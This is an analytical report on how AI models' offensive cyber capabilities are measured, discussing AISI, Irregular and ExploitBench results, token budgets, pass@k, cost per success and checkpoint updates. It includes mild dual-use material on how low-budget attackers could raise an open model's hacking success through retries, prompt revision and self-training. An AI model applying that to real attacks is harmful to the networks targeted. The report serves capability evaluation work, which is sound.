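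An 80% horizon can be located only if the tasks include some that the model often fails. If a model solves nearly everything up to 12 hours, a curve that starts to fall at 15 hours fits the results about as well as one that starts to fall at 100 hours. An unconstrained fit to a perfect record would put the horizon at infinity. AISI's later analysis uses a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values, but the estimate for such a model then depends heavily on the penalty.

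Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model could reliably solve 80% of all possible tasks of this length and none of the others, it would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six tasks drawn at random. A model that could solve only 61% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Repeating attempts at the same six tasks would not reduce this uncertainty.

AISI calculates its margins of error by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times, and the upper margins for these two models are very wide. Resampling only reuses tasks in the suite, so it cannot show how either model would do on a task lasting several days. The results show that both models beat the earlier trend, but not by how much. AISI says the results could be an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. No post title on AISI's blog between August and late November 2026 mentions a new time-horizon estimate.

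### Success rates on expert-level tasks

Success rates avoid the extrapolation. AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, and the top one, "expert", covers work that typically needs ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. By spring 2026, only this level still separated the leading models. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of tasks at the level below, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's evaluation of that model. It gives these averages for the expert level:

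| Model | Expert tasks solved | Equivalent out of 105 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

The last column is an inference, based on two facts: all four percentages match what 21 tasks with five runs each would produce, and AISI averaged five runs per task in its April tests. If the inference is right, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three successful runs. If a model either always or never solved each of the 21 tasks, a score near 70% would have a standard error of about 10 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some of this error, but a gap of 2.8 points is far too small to rank them, and The Decoder notes that it falls within the margin of error. The gap of about 16 to 23 points between the top pair and the bottom pair is much more likely to be real.

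In its April post, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Neither that post nor The Decoder's article explains why this score differs from the 68.6% figure. The difference of about four points is larger than GPT-5.5's lead, so GPT-5.5 ranks first only if the lower Mythos Preview score is used.

A newer model with a higher average can still do worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so someone who depends on one skill cannot assume that the latest model has improved at it.

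### Measuring the gap in months

A fixed set of tasks can also show how far one group of models trails another in time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 of the institute's 96 narrow tasks, because AISI also had older models' results on those. Every model got five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

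A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in points, because points mean less as scores approach 100%. But the lag depends on the test. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls on the range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

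AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Using the same scaffold for every model removes one difference between the tests, but the scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

### The 32-step range

In AISI's April comparison on "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so neither the token budget nor the number of attempts explains the difference. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack.

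Comparisons with older models on the same chart are less even. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million, so the gap between GPT-4o's end point and Mythos Preview's reflects different budgets as well as different models. Comparing the two curves at 10 million tokens removes the difference in budget, but it leaves out most of what Mythos Preview can do.

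The steps are not equally difficult. If the seventeenth is much harder than the sixteenth, many models will stop at 16, and a slightly more skilled model could complete the seventeenth and several easier steps after it. Mythos Preview got six steps further, but that doesn't mean it was 6/16, or 38%, more capable.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench grades how far a model gets in exploiting known V8 flaws. It supplies the patch that fixed each flaw, so the model does not have to find the flaw itself. In the main comparison, every model has the same control software, prompt, six tools and 300-turn limit. Each model gets three runs at each of the 41 flaws and receives credit for anything it achieves in any of them. Fixed programs check the 16 possible achievements using random values that change each time, so a model cannot pass by repeating a memory address from a published exploit.

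V8 has a sandbox meant to keep an attacker who corrupts part of V8's memory from reaching the rest of the program. The table groups the achievements by how far they take the attacker and shows the number of flaws on which each model got that far.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Memory control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Ran arbitrary code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
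| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws. None of the eight public models achieved it on any flaw, although their results at the earlier stages differed widely.

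The widest gap in the table is between Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and public models, at least one of which, GPT-5.5, also dates from April 2026. It should therefore not be read as a gap between generations. Lee and Brumley observe that results within Anthropic's range track model size. If a developer withheld its strongest model and later released a similar one, a chart of public models would show a sudden jump, although the capability had existed for months.

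Lee and Brumley also tested the effect of the scaffold by running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. They call its single success there a small gain beside the 18 flaws that separate it from Mythos Preview. That is fair for the last column of the table but less so for the middle. Codex CLI raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained memory control inside the sandbox from 13 to 20. Mythos Preview reached 35 in the uniform set-up, so the scaffold closed about a third of the 22-flaw gap. No other model ran in its developer's scaffold, so these results are not enough to calculate the interaction between model and scaffold.

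In another version of the test, the control software coached the model by sending a prompt when it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it had used three-quarters of its turns and when it tried to stop early. Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained memory control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because far more of Gemini's runs ended in technical failures. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on which set-up is used, even though each comparison holds the set-up fixed. Mythos Preview's lead was more stable, since with coaching it still ran arbitrary code on 16 flaws and the other models did so on none.

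One objection is that 300 turns is not the same amount of work for every model. The number of tokens written per turn varied about threefold between models, and a run by Mythos Preview cost four times as much as one by GPT-5.5. Prices differ between developers for many reasons, but Mythos Preview may well have used more computation per turn. Lee and Brumley reply that the weaker models typically stalled before they ran out of turns, with widely varying numbers left. A shortage of turns is therefore an unlikely explanation for their failures, but we still don't know how the public models would have done with more computation per turn.

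Counting only runs that gained memory control inside the sandbox, Mythos Preview needed 139 turns on average, GPT-5.5 needed 155 and Opus 4.7 needed 161. The number of turns varied a lot from run to run, but the averages suggest that Mythos Preview's advantage came less from speed than from how often it gained memory control and what it could do next.

### Models released since June 2026

Newer models have since taken some of the same tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these averages:

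| | "The Last Ones", steps out of 32 | ExploitBench, arbitrary code | ExploitBench, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 20 of 41 | 76.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0 of 41 | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given | 24% |

The 76.2% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards, so these scores measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

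On the range, the best average rose from 22 steps to 28.5 in about three months. The later figure is an average over a group of leading models, which may include updated versions of older ones. On ExploitBench, the July figure of 20 flaws is close to Mythos Preview's 18 in May, but the two may not be comparable, because Lee and Brumley credited a model with its best result from three runs, while the July figure is an average. If models typically solve fewer flaws in a single run than in the best of three, the real improvement is larger than two flaws.

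An average of 28.5 steps out of 32 leaves little room for further gains, so AISI built harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

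If all three models had the same tools and limits, this is about as clear a difference between older and newer models as a test can produce. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 78%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is harder to judge because the count covers only the runs it finished.

But scores of 0% and 100% don't show how large the improvement was. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been missing one skill or many, and the newer models may have passed narrowly or easily. Time and cost still vary when every run succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

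The range was also easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows defences for technical reasons. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack. These weaknesses matter much less for comparing the models than for claims about real company networks, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed.

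### Why a curve of leaders cannot show progress within a line

AISI fits its doubling time only to the most capable models at each point in time, and a chart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise connects the "best-so-far models". Like Irregular's curve, both the estimate and the chart show what the best available systems can do, but not how fast any one developer's models are improving.

Suppose the longest horizon is 10 minutes in January, 20 in July, 40 the next January and 80 the next July. The curve of leaders then has a doubling time of six months. One developer may have released all four models in a single line, in which case the horizon within that line also doubled every six months. But the curve would be the same if four developers had each released one model and never updated it, even though no line would have improved.

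The curve also omits progress behind the leader. If another developer's line goes from 5 minutes to 35 during the first year but never takes the lead, the curve doesn't show that sevenfold improvement. The leaders' doubling time can therefore be longer or shorter than that of a typical line.

Choosing the highest score at each date also adds an upward bias, because the highest score often reflects luck as well as ability. If three equally capable models take a test, the best score will on average be 0.85 standard errors above their true level; with ten models, it will be 1.5. A tester who evaluates more models each year will therefore see the top score rise a little even if the models do not improve. This bias is too small to explain jumps like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but it could affect a doubling time estimated from a few close results.

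Leaving out one model at a time does not solve any of these problems, because the remaining points are still leading models from different developers. To estimate the rate of improvement within one developer's line of models, a tester has to fit a trend to that line alone, include the releases that never led, and keep the scaffold and token cap the same.

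## How much more can one model do with a larger budget and better methods?

A model's score can rise without a new release. Testers and attackers can let the model work longer, give it more attempts, or improve the instructions and software around it. They can also train it further if its weights are public.

### The AISI and Irregular budget study

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap it used to estimate time horizons, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model cannot read 50 million tokens at once, so AISI's scaffold used compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work to fit the model's context window. Irregular used a similar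 method.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add 5.4 points. At the same rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This does not mean that the average score rose by eight points, because the score also depends on how often the models repeat a success.

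Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. AISI cautions that it cannot say precisely how much of this came from the scaffold or the models. All the models had the same type of scaffold, which suggests that newer models make better use of long attempts. But AISI added compaction to make the larger budget usable, so the gain came from the budget and compaction combined. AISI also had too few runs to estimate any success rate precisely.

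The tests were fairly cheap. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

Earlier models often gained little from extra budget. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that every model did better with more tokens, but that most stopped improving far below their limits. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one unnamed model's performance on Cybench. This is weak evidence of what a limit of 50 million would do.

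### Why success follows the logarithm

In July 2026, AISI took 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one with the time a human expert would take. The token requirement grew roughly in proportion to human time. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work would take billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour range, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

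Suppose one task in a suite needs about 1 million tokens, another 2 million, another 4 million and so on. Each doubling of the budget then lets the model solve one more task, and the average score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget. The line is smooth only because it averages over many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed for any one task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A model's chance of solving that task therefore stays low until the budget approaches that range, and then climbs quickly.

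This is why one long attempt can succeed where many short ones fail. If a task needs about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million each use the same total and will probably all fail.

A larger budget also does little when something other than tokens limits the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks, including AISI's hacking tasks. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, added only 0.3 points, and scores on a set of medical conversations barely changed after 16,000 tokens. But on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

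That last result is weaker than it sounds. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score rose over the final doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes out of 355 would be enough. The result means that a score at 50 million tokens may still be below the model's ceiling, but some of the models may have been close to theirs.

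### The gap between generations depends on the budget

If newer models gain more from each doubling, their lead over older ones grows with the budget. Take an invented example in which an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 3 points per doubling, while a newer one scores 35% and gains 6:

| Budget | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
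| 8 million tokens | 39% | 53% | 14 points |
| 64 million tokens | 48% | 71% | 23 points |

A tester with the smallest budget would correctly report that the newer model is a minor improvement, and a tester with the largest would correctly report a major one. The 18-point difference between the improvements they measure is the interaction between model and budget. If a chart showed only the older model's 30% and the newer model's 71%, averaging over the two orders in which model and budget could be changed would attribute 14 points of the 41-point gap to the model and 27 to the budget.

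AISI's time horizons show a similar pattern. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. At the leading edge of AISI's trend, the same change lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The difference between the two horizons therefore grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but their ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. Anyone who says that larger budgets widen the gap should specify whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

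The effect of the budget also depends on how the newer model improves on the older one. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish reach (the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs to solve them). On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability came mostly on harder tasks. If a newer model were only more efficient, its lead would be largest at small budgets, because the older model would catch up when given more tokens. An advantage in reach may appear only at large budgets.

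The gap shrinks in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which ran several models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, with a limit on token spending per attempt. The study then rescored the completed attempts with a cap of $0.80, counting an attempt as a success only if it had solved the task before spending that much. The models had no information about their spending limit, so a lower cap would not have changed how they worked.

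| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved in the full run | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 was 36 points at $0.80 and 20 points in the full run. GPT-5.5 had already solved nearly everything at low cost, so it had little left to gain. Developers also charge different prices per token, so comparing models at equal cost can give a different result from comparing them at equal token counts.

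The result for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an unusually clean measurement of a gain within one model. Only the spending cap changed, from $0.80 to $2.10, while the weights, scaffold, tasks and individual attempts stayed the same. However, a replay like this cannot show a loss, because every task solved within $0.80 is also solved within $2.10. It also cannot show what a model would do differently if it were told its budget.

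More spending did not help DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same way on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues also asked it to investigate past attacks using security logs. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Another way to spend a larger budget is to start again, and pass@k measures how much that helps. The simple formula for it, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, needs the model's true chance of success, *p*. A tester has only a record of *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, and estimates the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as:

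pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, 126 of the 792 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is 84%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 76%. Testers prefer the formula with combinations because the simpler one gives answers that are too low on average.

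Evaluators make the estimate for each task and then average over tasks, so the average single-attempt score is not enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. Five attempts would raise a model's score from 58% to nearly 99% if it had a 58% chance of solving each task, but would add nothing if it always solved 58% of the tasks and never solved the rest.

Repetition is useful to an attacker only if the target allows it. Someone analysing their own copy of a program can restore it after each failure and try again as many times as their budget allows. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and repeated attempts on a live network may alert its defenders. The attacker also needs to know when an attempt has worked. This is usually obvious in hacking, because the attacker either gets in or does not, just as a model in a capture-the-flag task either gets the flag or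 does not. Pass@k with a large *k* is therefore a realistic measure of what an attacker could do against a target that can be reset, while pass@1 is more realistic for one that cannot.

Whether to continue an attempt or start a new one depends on how long the current one has run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two options using Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The best of ten independent attempts has odds of 10 to 1 against a single further attempt, so repetition gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. With small budgets, several AI systems gained more than this by running longer attempts, but with large budgets they gained less. Once the gain drops below 400 points, extra tokens are better used on a new attempt, if the target allows one.

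### Five ways to improve one open model

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker with little money could improve a model without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and excluded any human expertise or assistance from a stronger model. They tested five methods:

| Method | What changes | When it happens |
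|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The number of attempts | During the attack, if the target resets |
| Longer attempts | The number of rounds per attempt | During the attack |
| Prompt revision | The model rewrites its instructions after a failure | During the attack, if the target resets |
| Self-training | The weights, using the model's own successful practice runs | Beforehand |
| Workflow revision | The model redesigns the steps its scaffold follows | Beforehand |

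Four of these change the set-up. Self-training creates a new checkpoint, although the developer has released nothing.

The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a collection from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues removed ten unsolvable tasks, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the final test. With up to 20 rounds per attempt, the original model and scaffold had an average pass@1 of 0.58 on those 36 tasks. Each method then had a budget of eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Renting one for that long would cost less than $36.

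Prompt revision produced the largest gain, raising the score by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 0.58 to at least 0.81. This is equivalent to going from about 21 solved tasks to at least 29. Prompt revision beat plain repetition even though the budget covered only 15 rounds of revision, compared with up to 33 ordinary attempts.

The baseline, however, counts only one attempt, while the improved score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Part of the 40% therefore comes from retrying rather than from better prompts. The comparison is fair for an attacker whose target resets, since that attacker would both retry and revise the prompts. Measuring the effect of prompt revision alone requires a baseline that repeats the original prompt within the same budget.

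An attacker who gets only one chance has fewer options. More rounds helped the model until about 40, after which it tended to repeat the same command. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight hours, including practice and the final test. It raised scores on the unseen tasks, but longer training made the model's solutions less varied, so extra attempts helped less. Revising the workflow also produced better designs, though results varied widely from one revision to the next.

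Wei and colleagues' margins of error cover variation between repeated runs, but not the choice of tasks. With only 36 tasks, a different selection could easily have moved either score by several points. A gain of 23 points is too large to dismiss on that basis, but the exact figure isn't a reliable estimate of the gain on other tests.

These scores are now out of date. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% of Cybench, which draws on much harder competitions, without any of the preparation that Wei and colleagues tested. Newer models can also keep making progress for much longer. Qwen stopped benefiting after 40 rounds, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving Cybench tasks after more than 800 tool calls. Better memory management in the newer scaffold may explain part of that difference.

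The 40% gain does not apply to newer models either. A model that already solves 94% of a benchmark can improve by at most 6 percentage points on it, and any further benefit from better methods would appear only on harder tasks. Wei and colleagues' advice to testers is now more useful than their numbers. They recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has.

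### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Testing until scores stop rising can be expensive, and it does not show whether an attacker would pay for the same result. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If an average attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost is *c* / *p*. Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges:

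| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% is low, but many criminals could afford $224. Irregular argues that such a challenge should count as practically solved. This makes sense for attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing, but much less for a spy agency attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt could expose the operation.

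The expected cost is an average, so an attacker who spends $224 on the first challenge has only about a 64% chance of succeeding. A 95% chance would cost about $670. The estimate can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. For example, one success in 24 attempts would produce a rate of 4.16%. If the reported 4.16% came from such a result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost from about $190 to $38,000.

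Successful attempts at the second challenge cost far less than the average attempt, because failed attempts ran until they reached the limit. If every success had come within the first $15, stopping all attempts there would have reduced the expected cost from $965 to $361 or less. But a limit that is too low would end attempts that were about to succeed. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks fell and then rose as the budget grew. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which this cost is lowest, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

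That point gives the lowest cost per success, but not the most a model can do. Kassianik and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved challenge with the $0.80 cap and $1.45 with the $2.10 cap. They appear to have divided the cost of all three runs by the average number of tasks solved in one run. Under Irregular's definition, the figures would be about $0.34 and $0.48, so the lower cap is cheaper per success either way. The higher cap produced 12 more successes in 117 attempts, at about $1.54 for each additional success, which would not deter any attacker. A tester who chose the lower cap would therefore underestimate the model's success rate by 10 percentage points.

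A budget for measuring risk should therefore depend on what an attacker would pay, even if that is well beyond the cheapest point. The amount spent matters most when a model never succeeds. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one the tester abandoned after $2. If repeated attempts are independent and all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the expected cost per success is at least a third of the money spent. That minimum is about $3,300 for the first task and 67 cents for the second.

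## How much do updates within one model line change the results?

Larger budgets and better prompts leave a model's weights alone. An update replaces the weights, sometimes without a change of name.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's two rounds of tests on Claude Mythos Preview are the clearest published case, because the product name, the ranges and the 100-million-token limit stayed the same. AISI published the second round about a month after the model's launch (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one finished it in 6 of 10.

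Fisher's exact test takes the 20 attempts and 9 successes as given and calculates how often a random split into two groups of ten would be at least as uneven as 6 to 3. If the two checkpoints were equally good, this would happen 37% of the time (p = 0.37), far above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

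The second range, "Cooling Tower", strengthens the case, since the first checkpoint never completed it and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, which AISI does not state, the p-value is 0.21 for this range alone and about 0.07 for a test that combines the two ranges while keeping their counts separate. The combined result is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but it does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

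Better attacks on ordinary networks could explain the newer checkpoint's gains on both ranges, without any new skill at attacking industrial control systems. "Cooling Tower" simulates such a system, but AISI explained in its first post that the earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

The average number of steps completed would be more informative than the number of completed attacks. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones". Its three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged almost 18. If the newer checkpoint's four failed runs also averaged almost 18 steps, its overall average would be about 26. If they stopped after seven steps, its average would still be 22, even though it completed twice as many attacks.

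GPT-5.5's reported scores also changed while its name stayed the same. OpenAI's system card reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of AISI's 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reports 3 of 10. On AISI's expert-level tasks, the system card gives a single-attempt success rate of 66.7%, second to another model, while the later figure of 71.4% put GPT-5.5 first. AISI had access to two checkpoints, one with fewer refusals, so the later figures may come from a different checkpoint or from new runs of the same one, and such small changes don't necessarily mean that the model improved.

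The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. AISI's April results therefore came from an older checkpoint than the one those partners had in May.

### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%

The largest reported gain within the GPT-5 line appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) repeats OpenAI's figures, so it does not confirm them independently.

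OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports pass@12 based on 16 runs of each professional-level task. The 76% is therefore the average chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, not the success rate on a first attempt. In each attempt, the newer model could use compaction to work through up to ten context windows. OpenAI names the improved ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of the gain.

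Compaction depends on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows, but the model can do this only if the scaffold supports it. The gain therefore probably comes from an interaction between model and scaffold, which a crossed test would measure. OpenAI has not published a score for GPT-5 with compaction or for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without it.

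Irregular's tests come close to providing the second of those scores. The company had compaction software but too little time to experiment with it, and it found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's skills "similar or slightly reduced" compared with GPT-5's. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Someone who saw only these results would have concluded that the update had brought no improvement.

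Irregular's results for later releases in the line also suggest that compaction mattered. The table gives average success rates from four OpenAI system cards.

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% | little use of compaction |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | automatic compaction, medium and hard tasks only |
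| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | Codex CLI, compaction, web search |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | not described |

Scores in the first two categories roughly doubled between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, even though Irregular had dropped the easy tasks. OpenAI used compaction with both models and found only a small difference in its own tests. Its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex describes the improvement on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, as incremental. The most likely reason the results differ is that Irregular's set-up changed between the two models and OpenAI's did not.

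METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks provide some evidence against this explanation. METR also had compaction software, but did not find that the model did significantly better with it. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the model, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Compaction may help most with hacking because, as OpenAI points out, security tools produce long logs that quickly fill a context window.

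Even a repeat test of one model can give a different score. Irregular retested GPT-5.2-Codex to compare it with GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate on network attacks was 68%, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The earlier figure was 79%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%, so it led by either 7 or 18 points, depending on which result is used. The scaffolds also differed, since GPT-5.3-Codex ran in Codex CLI and at least one of the two older models in the comparison ran in Irregular's own scaffold.

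### The GPT-5 line on OpenAI's own range

OpenAI's internal cyber range allows a longer comparison. It consists of separate scenarios, and a model passes one if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. For the original version, OpenAI reported results for all the early releases on four scenarios. GPT-5 passed none of them, GPT-5-Codex two, GPT-5.1 one and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all four. The line includes both general and coding models, and a later general model can do worse than an earlier coding one.

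OpenAI later added scenarios, so the published percentages are not comparable from one system card to the next. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell from 81.8% to 60% because OpenAI added four scenarios and the model failed them all. Counting passes on the older and newer scenarios separately removes this problem:

| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 newer scenarios | Published pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 81.8%, later 60% |
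| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | not run | 63.6%, later 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 72.7%, later 53.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 93.3% |

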